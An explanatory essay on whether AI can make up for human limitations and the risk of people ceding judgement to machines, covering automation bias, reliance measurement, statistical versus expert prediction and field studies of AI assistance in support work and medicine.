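# AI as a remedy for human limitations, and the risk of ceding judgement to machines

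## What does it mean to cede judgement to a machine?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as recognising what is in a picture, estimating which patients will fall ill, drafting a letter or answering a question. Part of its appeal is that people do this work imperfectly. They forget, get tired, decide similar cases differently, and know very little about most subjects. A machine without those weaknesses could make up for them, though it will have weaknesses of its own. But its help can also leave people with less and less to decide. People cede judgement to a machine when they let its output settle a question instead of weighing it themselves.

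Research on ceding judgement to machines developed in fields like aviation, where the machine did one well-defined job, but machines now do a much wider range of jobs. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (November 2026) describes people using generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, to offload tasks, try out ideas, do work they lack the skill for, and study. Earlier tools extended people's reach in specific, bounded tasks, whereas current systems can also stand in for analysis, reasoning, judgement and creative work, according to *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026).

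### Human limits and four ways to make up for them

The most familiar human limits are in memory and attention. People miss appointments, and a nurse at the end of a shift skips a line on a chart. Simple tools already help a great deal. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments in which external reminders cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more.

Inconsistency and bias are a different problem, because the person has the facts and still judges badly. Doctors, for instance, tend to give too much weight to evidence that fits the diagnosis they already have in mind, a habit that *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* singles out as relevant to machine advice. Other limitations include a lack of knowledge or skill, as when a patient cannot understand a lab report, and physical or sensory limits, as when a blind shopper needs a person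 or a machine to read the label.

The last kind of limitation is weak foresight and self-control, as when people mean to save for old age and don't. When someone forgets an appointment, nobody disputes that they wanted to keep it, so a reminder helps them do what they wanted. But someone who spends their savings wanted both to keep the money and, at least at the time, to spend it. A machine that prevents the spending has to favour one of those wishes over the other.

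Armitage and Redshaw (2024) point out in *Can you help me?* that people have long made up for their limits by asking others for reminders, ideas, and skills they don't have themselves. Whether outside help means ceding judgement depends on the form it takes.

A program can help a doctor prescribe by supplying information she lacks, such as which drugs interact badly, by checking her choice and warning her of problems, or by training her on practice cases and marking her answers. It can also write the prescription itself. Only this last arrangement removes her judgement by design, because it leaves her nothing to decide. In the others, the decision is still formally hers.

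In practice, each of these uses can end up replacing the person's judgement. A program that supplies a complete draft along with the facts leaves the doctor little to do except sign. A tutor that hands out answers does not train the student, and *Cognitive Debt* (2026) offers a usable test of whether training has happened, namely whether the person can do the task better unaided afterwards. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) similarly sorts medical AI by whether it monitors, augments or automates a doctor's reasoning. It warns that the interface, the way the system expresses confidence and the workflow can all change who really holds authority, whatever the official label.

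### When a checker ends up deciding: omission and commission

Checking a person's work may seem the safest role for a machine, because the person acts first and the program only flags possible errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested this arrangement with 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients, and each patient's list included one drug that was clearly unsafe for them. For three patients, the prescribing software gave correct alerts. For another three it gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For the remaining three it malfunctioned, missing the unsafe drug and flagging a safe one.

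Without alerts, the students missed the unsafe drug in 49% of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%, but faulty alerts raised it to 78%. The researchers had warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and had told them always to verify against a drug reference built into the system.

Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is an *error of omission*, while acting on wrong machine output is an *error of commission*. The students also made many errors of commission, leaving out the safe drug in 64% of the cases with a false alarm, compared with 7% of the cases without software support. Both kinds of error count as *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. Errors of omission are easier to overlook because a checker raises no alert most of the time, and a busy user can easily take that to mean nothing is wrong.

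The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a flight simulation in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events on their instruments. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced the events, but it failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of these, even though they knew the instruments were always accurate.

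Over all 100 events, though, the students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. Removing the aid would therefore have been a poor remedy, even though it made its users perform worse when it failed.

### Trust is not reliance

Skitka's students made these errors by relying too heavily on the aid, even though they did not trust it very much. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

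Trusting a machine is different from relying on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is acting on a machine's output, however one feels about the machine. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape actions such as reliance, but other factors can interfere at each step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up would take more effort than it saves.

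People can also rely on a system without fully trusting it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites work in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to what people will do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes that expressed trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately.

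People can rely on a machine too much or too little. *Over-reliance* means accepting output that is wrong. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. *Under-reliance* means rejecting output that is right. Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

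### Counting the outcomes

Suppose an insurance clerk must pay or refuse each of 100 claims, and a program that recommends a decision on every claim is right on 80 of them.

| | Clerk follows the advice | Clerk overrides the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | 70 (correct decision) | 10 (mistake: under-reliance) | 80 |
| **Advice is wrong** | 12 (mistake: over-reliance) | 8 (correct decision) | 20 |
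| **Total** | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The clerk decided 78 claims correctly, two fewer than if she had always followed the program. The problem was which advice she overrode. Her level of caution seems sensible, since she followed the program 82 times, about as often as it was right. But she would have scored 98 if all 18 overrides had corrected the program's mistakes, and 62 if they had all rejected good advice.

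*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that how often people follow an AI determines only a range for their accuracy. If the AI is right with frequency *p* and people follow it with frequency *r*, their accuracy on yes-or-no decisions can be anywhere from *p* − (1 − *r*) to *p* + (1 − *r*), provided they override the AI no more often than it errs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides the loss into two parts, one from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and one from failing to distinguish the cases where people should follow it from those where they shouldn't. The clerk's problem is mostly the second, so a general instruction to trust the program more, or to trust it less, would do little to help.

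Real people can do worse than the clerk. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Across all versions of the display, participants overrode right advice in about 21 of every 100 judgements and wrong advice in about 10. They therefore got about 64 right, whereas always following the AI would have got them 75. The participants were ordinary buyers, not car dealers, and they got no feedback to help them learn when the AI erred.

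The clerk may follow the program's advice to pay a bad claim that she would have paid anyway, so her agreement alone doesn't show that the program influenced her. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares people's decisions before and after they see the advice, and counts over-reliance only when someone switches from the right answer to the wrong one. Suppose the clerk would have made 7 of her 12 "over-reliance" mistakes without the program. Then the program caused 5 mistakes and failed to prevent the other 7.

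Researchers have not settled how to count over-reliance. According to Raees and Papangelis, an older convention counts people as over-reliant if they were wrong, got wrong advice and stayed wrong, while a newer one excludes such cases. Twenty of their 22 experiments used the before-and-after method. This method gives cleaner evidence of influence, but it makes people commit to their own answer first, which people who ask a chatbot directly often haven't done.

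### Offloading and surrender

A clerk who reads the file, thinks it over and agrees with the program is recorded the same way as a clerk who accepts the program's answer without opening the file. Only the first has exercised judgement, and psychologists have separate words for the two behaviours.

*Cognitive offloading* means using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as counting on one's fingers or writing a note. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, which comes from the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert. With a machine, offloading means handing over part of the work while still directing it and taking responsibility for the result. *Cognitive surrender*, a newer idea named in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny.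 In their experiments, most people who consulted the chatbot did this even when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave distinguish offloading from surrender by how a person gets from a question to an answer. In offloading, the person thinks about the problem, gets something from the machine, and thinks again before answering. In surrender, the person has at most a brief intuition before adopting the machine's answer as their own.

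How much judgement a person can cede depends partly on the tool. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to work out which sum to do. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) contrasts calculators, spreadsheets and search engines with generative AI, which can do the reasoning too. The part of the task a person hands over also matters. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) argues that offloading routine computation frees effort for harder thinking, but offloading evaluation risks eroding the ability that makes the machine's help useful.

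Surrender is not the same as over-reliance, however. Someone can adopt an answer without reading it and be right, and Shaw and Nave call surrender "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. Surrender can also be hard for an observer to distinguish from judgement. A person who learned years ago that the weather forecast is usually good, and now takes an umbrella without a second thought, has arguably used their judgement once and still relies on it, but they act just like someone who never judged the forecast at all.

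The table also applies only to questions that have a right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance as either adopting wrong output or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable, and the second can happen without any error. Personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer to check against, so uncritical agreement is harder to detect there and, they suggest, potentially more consequential. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) explains that a belief, unlike a stored phone number, guides a person's later actions and commits them to things, and that a person who offloads a belief ends up holding it as if they had reached it independently. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to move a parent into a care home may get a sensible reply. If they act on it without asking what they themselves owe the parent, they have ceded the decision, and counting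 right and wrong advice would not reveal this.

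## Why expect AI to make up for human limits?

People who expect AI to make up for human limits have different reasons. Some want machines to take over the tedious work that goes along with thinking. Others expect machines to judge more consistently than people, or to help people act as they would want to if they stopped to reflect. These hopes require different kinds of machine, so evidence that one is realistic may not support the others.

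### Clearing away clerical work

One early argument, in Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), began with the psychologist's record of his own working hours in 1957. He reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours on calculations to make six sets of experimental results comparable, then learned what he wanted from them in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he chose what to attempt largely by how much clerical work it would take.

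Licklider reasoned that clerical work limits what people can think about and that machines do it better, so a person working closely with a computer would think much more effectively than a person alone. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while the computer would run the calculations, plot the graphs and test the hypotheses against data. His evidence was a diary of his own work, which he admitted was thin, but many people will recognise the pattern from tasks such as reformatting a spreadsheet.

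In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) broadened the argument by defining augmentation as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it and to solve it. He argued that people can manage complex problems only because they have physical tools, language, methods and training. Their achievements therefore depend on this whole system, and raw intelligence is rarely the limit. A better tool can improve the system, especially if people also develop new methods and train themselves to use it.

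Engelbart imagined an architect designing a building on a screen, with a computer as his "clerk". The architect thinks to check whether glare from the windows could blind a driver on the road above, and the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Few architects would have attempted that calculation by hand.

Licklider guessed that this division of labour might last 10 years or 500, and conceded that machines alone would probably do most thinking in the distant future. Machines have since taken on much of the work he reserved for people. By late 2026, AI systems could propose hypotheses, design tests for them and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

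In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, Schneier (2025) describes three stages that chess has already gone through. People were best at first, then a good player with a good computer could beat either alone, and now the best computer wins. Under the argument from clerical work, people have a lasting role only if there is something they continue to do better than machines or ought to do themselves.

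### Formulas against experts

Another argument concerns the quality of human judgement. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) defended the idea of *bounded rationality*, which holds that people have limited knowledge and ability to calculate. They therefore *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough, whereas economists traditionally assumed that people choose the best option available.

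Simon applied the same limit to computers. A program that plans delivery routes, for example, can find the best route in a simplified world without traffic, or a decent route in a more realistic one. Faster computers raise the limit but don't remove it. Simon's view is therefore a reason to use machines, but not to expect perfect decisions from them.

Studies can test whether machines judge better than people, and the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the question its standard form in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. An expert can weigh the facts about a person in his head, which Meehl called the clinical method, or a fixed rule can combine them, for instance by adding up points. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, about 20 studies had compared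 the two methods by 1954. After correction for a statistical error in one study, the rule equalled or beat the experts in all of them.

Possibly the earliest comparison of statistical and expert predictions came from Illinois in 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 paroled prisoners, such as age, offence and previous convictions, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

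Having more information did not necessarily make experts better than a formula at prediction. In a 1943 study by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors interviewed new students and read their test results and personal records before predicting their grades. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

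In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled research on predicting human health and behaviour. On average, rules were about 10% more accurate than experts. The rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Grove and Meehl counted the results of the same 136 studies. The rule won in 64, the experts won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. They called a result a tie if the gap was smaller than, for example, the gap between 50% and 60% correct. The rule therefore won in 47% of the studies, which is the end of the range that most favours rules.

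The experts had more information than the rule in most of the studies, and never had less. Years of experience made little difference. The researchers had hoped to find areas where experts excel, but the eight studies in which experts beat the rule had nothing obvious in common.

The advantage of rules over human judgement is dependable, but it may be small. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance that put it at about an eighth of a standard deviation. But even a rule that is only as accurate as human judgement can be the better choice if it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

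Many professionals reply that they use both a formula and their own judgement. Grove and Meehl answer that this is impossible when the two disagree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts she will do badly, the school can't both admit and reject her. Unless someone decides in advance which prediction to follow, the committee will follow the formula only when it matches the committee's own judgement.

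Another common reply is that statistics describe groups, whereas each person is unique. Grove and Meehl ask readers to imagine a doctor who recommends a risky operation but won't tell the patient how often it works, because the patient is unique. The patient would rightly object, since the success rate is the best available guide to what will happen to him.

These replies have not changed practice much. *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment* reports a survey in which about one in ten clinicians said they used a statistical method to reach their final assessment, while 80% said they weighed the information by experience and judgement. Stubbornness may not be the only reason, since the report also describes a shortage of validated, easy-to-use models that meet regulatory requirements, and warns that algorithms trained on small or biased data can do harm.

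The rules in these studies predicted a definite outcome, and researchers checked the predictions against what happened. The results don't support AI in general, though they are often taken that way. If a chatbot reads a prisoner's file and offers an opinion about parole, that opinion deserves no more trust than one from a psychiatrist with no track record until someone has checked a few hundred of the chatbot's opinions in the same way.

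The rules also depended on people for their inputs. A 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia used a 30-item scale that included psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient. The scale correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff. The psychiatrists evidently noticed useful things about their patients but combined them badly. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that several scholars have therefore proposed that people choose what to measure and let a model combine the measurements.

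### Bias, noise and what consistency can fix

Rules do well partly because they treat like cases alike. The book *Noise*, by Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, distinguishes two kinds of error. *Bias* is error in a shared direction, as when every sales forecast is too optimistic. *Noise* is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree.

Noise can be surprisingly large. Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. In an insurance study, the underwriters' prices varied five times as much as executives had expected. Some of the variation comes from judges who are generally harsher than others, and some from changes in the same judge's mood or tiredness. Often the largest part comes from judges responding differently to particular kinds of case, such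 as those with a vulnerable victim.

Bias and noise do equal damage if one measures error by averaging the squares of the mistakes:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose four underwriters in one office price a policy that should cost $1,000, and all of them quote $1,100. In a second office, two underwriters quote $900 and two quote $1,100. The first office has a bias of $100 and no noise, and the second has noise of $100 and no bias. Both have a mean squared error of 10,000.

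If we replaced each office with a rule that always quoted its average price, the second office's rule would quote exactly $1,000 every time, but the first office's would still overcharge every customer by $100. Consistency removes noise but not bias, and Sibony and Sunstein acknowledge that an algorithm trained on biased data may even add bias.

In *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, Relihan quotes Kahneman's summary that noise "sets a ceiling about how accurate you can be". The full argument for consistency is that people cannot weigh everything and weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next, while a fixed rule weighs them the same way every time. A good rule should therefore predict at least as well as people do, which is what Meehl found.

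This argument applies less well to chatbots than to formulas. Sibony and Sunstein call algorithms noise-free because the same inputs should produce the same outputs. But a chatbot's output is usually partly random, and two people rarely describe a problem in the same words, so it can give different advice on the same case. An organisation that wants consistent advice from a chatbot has to test for consistency.

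### Missing organs and extended minds

The German philosopher Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976) thought that the function of technology is to make up for human weakness. *Man as a deficient being*, published by DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, summarises his view that humans lack the strong instincts and specialised bodies that fit other animals to their surroundings. They survive by changing their surroundings to suit themselves. *Arnold Gehlen*, a scholarly account of his view of technology, explains that tools and machines compensate for the missing organs.

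A tool can make up for human limits by standing in for an organ that people lack, strengthening one they have, or relieving them of effort. Gehlen, in *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (1957), gives the aeroplane as an example of all three, since it replaces the wings people never grew, outperforms any flying animal and spares travellers the effort of moving themselves. If people have always survived by compensating for their deficiencies, it seems natural to expect them to use AI to compensate for poor memory and weak reasoning.

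The history makes the hope plausible, but extending it to thought raises a problem. Gehlen held that human intellect frees people from having to adapt their bodies as animals do. A cart relieves its owner's back and leaves the owner able to think about where to go, but a machine that relieves people of thinking takes over the faculty they use to make up for all their other weaknesses.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offer a way to resist this worry. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind, in which case using it is a way of thinking rather than a substitute for it. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, just as Inga, whose memory is good, recalls it.

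Clark and Chalmers assume that something counts as part of thinking because of the job it does, wherever it is. Otto's notebook does the job that memory does for Inga. They conclude that Otto had a belief about where the museum was even before he looked it up, just as Inga had one before she recalled it.

Clark and Chalmers count only some tools as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him and uses it regularly, can easily find things in it, and accepts what he reads without hesitation. They add, more tentatively, that he once consciously accepted the information and wrote it down for that reason.

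Like Otto's notes, a chatbot on a phone is always at hand and easy to consult, and many people accept its answers automatically. Otto can reasonably accept his notes without checking because he has already judged them once. But someone who asks a chatbot a new question has never judged the answer, so it is more like advice from another person than like a memory. Adopting it automatically is what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

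The extended mind is therefore a good argument for tools that store and return a person's own conclusions, such as a calendar or a searchable archive of notes, but a much weaker one for tools that reach conclusions on a person's behalf. It also doesn't guarantee that either kind of tool is accurate, because if Otto writes down the wrong address, the belief in his notebook is false.

### Decisions people would endorse later

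The most ambitious argument is that AI could help large numbers of people decide well. *Design Sketches* (2026), which its publisher, the research organisation Forethought, calls a rough research note, starts from the gap between how well people could decide and how well they do. People are badly informed because learning takes effort, they lose track of their situation because gathering facts is hard, and under pressure they act against their considered values. Suitable AI tools could in principle reduce each of these problems, so that people make more decisions they still endorse later.

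Forethought adds that many serious problems begin with decisions that look obviously bad in hindsight, such as signing a contract without reading the fine print. If individuals and governments made fewer such mistakes, humanity would be better able to manage the risks of AI itself. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) extends the idea to groups, with tools that would track how reliable a public figure's past statements were, or find agreements that suit both sides in a negotiation.

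For individuals, Forethought sketches five tools. They include a feed that recommends what people will later be glad to have read, a tutor that builds lessons around gaps in a person's knowledge, a system that prepares a briefing before a decision, and a coach that asks probing questions. The fifth is a "guardian angel", which runs in the background and steps in before a mistake. For a tired employee about to send an angry email to her manager, it might work like this:

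1. It reads the draft and checks who will receive it, what else is on her calendar and what she has already promised. It keeps this information on her own device where possible.
2. Classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories, look for common risks to her money, privacy, legal position or relationships. Others look for signs that she is tired, rushed or upset.
3. The system chooses a response to match the danger. It may do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. If she has agreed to it, the system may also alert someone she trusts.
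4. It offers alternatives, such as a calmer draft, a delay until morning or a second opinion from a colleague. She can accept one, discuss it or send the email anyway.

The employee still decides, and Forethought wants all such tools to inform people's choices without constraining or manipulating them. But the guardian angel is not neutral, because its designers would measure success by what she endorses later rather than what she wants at the time. That is probably right for an angry email, but when someone is deciding whether to leave a safe job, it is less clear whether their judgement now or in ten years should count. People also tend to come to accept what they have done, and a persuasive machine could help them do so, which would make later approval a poor test of whether it had served them well.

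A guardian angel is a checker, like the prescribing software, so its users could also come to miss whatever it fails to flag, as the medical students did. Forethought recognises that such a tool would need to be very reliable, but mainly because users would otherwise find it annoying. Forethought's proposals are designs, and only trials could show whether they would help people make better decisions.

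Leaders of AI companies have expressed still wider hopes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He also saw promise in an AI coach that would study a person's interactions with others and help them be the best version of themselves. Amodei was describing what might happen if things went well, and his company sells AI.

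### Using help takes some of the abilities people lack

A general remedy for human limits would have to work whatever a person lacked. But to get good help from AI, people must notice that they need it, ask for it in a useful way, and judge the answer. A tenant who signs a bad lease may never have thought to check it, or may not have known which clause to ask about. If a chatbot tells him the lease is fine, he may be unable to tell whether that is true.

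Engelbart's architect had no such trouble, because he knew enough about buildings and roads to ask about the glare. Engelbart counted training among the things that make a tool effective. Similarly, Forethought concedes that some of the people who would gain most from its reflective coach may be among the least likely to use it, because they would need to be open to changing their minds. It worries particularly about important decision-makers in governments and AI laboratories.

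The objection is weak when the limitation is poor memory. A forgetful person usually knows she is forgetful and can set a reminder while she still remembers the appointment. She uses good judgement to make up for bad memory. Someone with sound judgement but little time is in a similar position.

Recognising a good answer is also often easier than producing one. When Licklider's graphs were finished, he saw the relationships in them at once. A shop owner who can't write software can still see whether a program prints the right receipts. But the tenant may not learn whether the advice was good until he tries to move out.

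Better tools can remove some of the burden. Current chatbots can ask clarifying questions when a request is vague, and a guardian angel would warn people without being asked. The tenant would no longer need to notice the danger himself, but he would still have to decide whether to heed the warning. A reliable adviser would most help people who are poor at telling good advice from bad, but they are also the least able to tell whether an adviser is reliable.

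### Questions that facts cannot settle

Schneier separates questions of fact, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, from questions about the right thing to do. He argues that patients should want a machine to read their test results if it does so better than a doctor. But there is no single right immigration policy, because the answer depends on what a society values, and he expects people to keep making such judgements.

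A chatbot in late 2026 will readily produce a detailed and well-argued immigration policy, but nobody can check it against the facts as Burgess could check his parole predictions. A good record on factual questions is therefore not enough to show that the machine should be trusted with immigration policy. Whether people may reasonably defer to a machine on moral questions is a separate matter, covered in a later section.

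Most real decisions involve questions of both fact and value, which makes Schneier's distinction hard to apply. A parole board has to consider how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, which is a question of fact, and how much risk justifies keeping him in prison, which is a question of value. A machine could help a great deal with the estimate while leaving the threshold to the board. But a program that reports only "release" or "do not release" has also applied a threshold, and the board may not notice.

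Noise raises the same problem. Sibony and Sunstein say that judges respond differently to particular cases partly because of their own values and preferences. A sentencing formula would remove those differences by applying one set of values to everyone. That may well be fairer than letting a defendant's sentence depend on which judge is assigned, but someone must still choose the values. Sibony and Sunstein also note that people may expect a fair hearing from a qualified human, which even an accurate formula would not provide.

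### Machines with human weaknesses

The hope that AI will correct human errors depends on AI not making the same ones. Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, compared human and artificial thinking across 363 articles and found shared weaknesses, including biases, distorted memory and decisions that are hard to explain. They argue that both people and AI rely heavily on statistical patterns and approximation. Their literature search ended in July 2025, so some of the errors they describe may be rarer in newer models.

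A shared weakness matters most when the person and the machine err on the same cases. If a doctor settles too early on a diagnosis of flu and describes the patient to fit it, a model that also tends to accept the first suggestion will only make her more confident. A model that made as many mistakes, but on other patients, would help her more, because its disagreement could prompt her to look again.

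Tremblay and colleagues also argue that critics who dismiss language models as mere pattern-matchers often assume an idealised picture of human thought. If people themselves reason largely from patterns and rules of thumb, then relying on patterns does not by itself disqualify a machine. It does not show that the machine is fit for the task either, so a practical decision should depend on how often people and machines each go wrong on that task.

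### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thinks that such comparisons omit an essential element, judgement. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that machines calculate, or *reckon*, but do not judge. A reckoning system may be enormously powerful at manipulating representations, but it has no commitment to whether the world is as it represents it. Smith describes judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation.

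On this view, a being that judges must direct its thought at the world itself. It must be able to tell a thing from a description of it, and what is actual from what is merely possible or impossible. It must also care about these differences. A program may correctly label a shadow on a scan as a tumour, but it has nothing at stake if it is wrong. Smith didn't claim that only humans could ever judge, but he saw nothing in existing approaches to AI that would lead to a machine that could.

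Smith fears that people will give machines tasks that require judgement. He also fears that they will be so impressed by reckoning that they come to expect nothing more from one another. He would use AI only where people are prepared to take responsibility for the categories, data and steps of inference it uses.

Smith wrote before chatbots came into wide use, and AI can now do far more than it could then. That does not refute him, because he expected reckoning to become ever more impressive. But given what AI systems could do by late 2026, his argument is not a safe basis for predicting that a machine will fail at a difficult intellectual task because it doesn't care about the result.

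Smith's standard is also very demanding for humans, and he admits that they often fall short of it. An official who approves forms at the end of a long day may give little thought to the people they affect. Choosing between the official and a machine requires knowing how often humans exercise the judgement they are capable of, and how bad the results are when they don't.

Smith also gives no test for telling which tasks need judgement. Burgess's count of 21 facts predicted failure on parole much better than three psychiatrists did, even though deciding whether a prisoner is fit for release seems clearly to need judgement. People's moral theories also affect which tasks they think need it. A utilitarian, who holds that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, could see many moral decisions as very hard calculations and might welcome a machine that was good at them.

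Smith can answer that an ideal still matters when people fail to meet it. If members of a parole board never read a prisoner's file, they have done something wrong, and the prisoner can demand an explanation from them. If a points table is used instead, he can demand an explanation only from the people who chose to use it. This is a good reason to keep people answerable for the decision, but it doesn't show that they should make the prediction themselves.

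## Do people with AI do better than people or AI alone?

Meehl's studies compared experts with formulas, but most people who use AI work together with it. There are two standards for judging the results. *Augmentation* means that a person does better with AI than without it. *Synergy* means that the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. A clinic deciding whether to buy a tool for its staff needs to know about augmentation. If it is deciding whether staff must approve everything the tool produces, it also needs to know about synergy, because it could let the tool work unsupervised instead.

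### Support agents and blind users

Some of the best evidence that AI can improve people's work comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2023) studied 5,172 support agents for a large software company as the company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

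Nearly all the gain went to the weaker and newer agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the rate for the most skilled fifth did not change significantly. Agents in their first month gained the most, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

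Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that the assistant spread the methods of the best agents to everyone else. The best agents themselves had little to learn from it, and the quality of their work fell slightly. They resolved fewer problems per chat, and their customers were less satisfied. The suggestions may have distracted them, or they may have accepted adequate replies when they could have written better ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

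Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, so the comparison was not fully random, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results. The study is therefore good evidence that agents do better with the assistant than without it (augmentation). It can't show whether agents and the assistant together do better than either alone (synergy), because the company never let the assistant answer customers by itself.

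AI can make an even bigger difference when someone cannot do a task at all. A blind shopper cannot read a printed label, so even an imperfect description helps. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela et al., 2026) describes a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people kept a diary for two weeks while using an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. Participants found the app fairly trustworthy, rating it 3.76 out of 5 on average, but it gave wrong answers to about 22% of their requests and declined to answer another 11%. A blind shopper also has no easy way to check the app's description of a label.

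### Doctors, on paper and with patients

Experienced doctors facing rare diseases are in a similar position to new support agents, because few have seen many cases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases with either internet search alone or search plus RaDaR, a language model trained on rare diseases. The 76 physicians who finished got 28% of cases right with search alone and 49% with RaDaR, and took about the same time.

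RaDaR also made physicians more confident when they were wrong. Those using it reported high confidence in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% for those who only had search. Doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis will often order another test or ask a colleague, so a mistake may do more harm when the doctor is confident.

Gains on written cases may not carry over to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a 2026 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with three-year diplomas provide much of the care. The trial randomly gave about half of its 103 officers a tool called AI Consult, which reads their notes and warns them of possible errors. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her catch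 a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She thought she would have missed it on any other day.

The trial covered 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers judged that officers with the tool wrote more complete notes and recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool but was still compatible with no effect. Failure was rare in both groups, so even a useful tool could have prevented few failures in two weeks.

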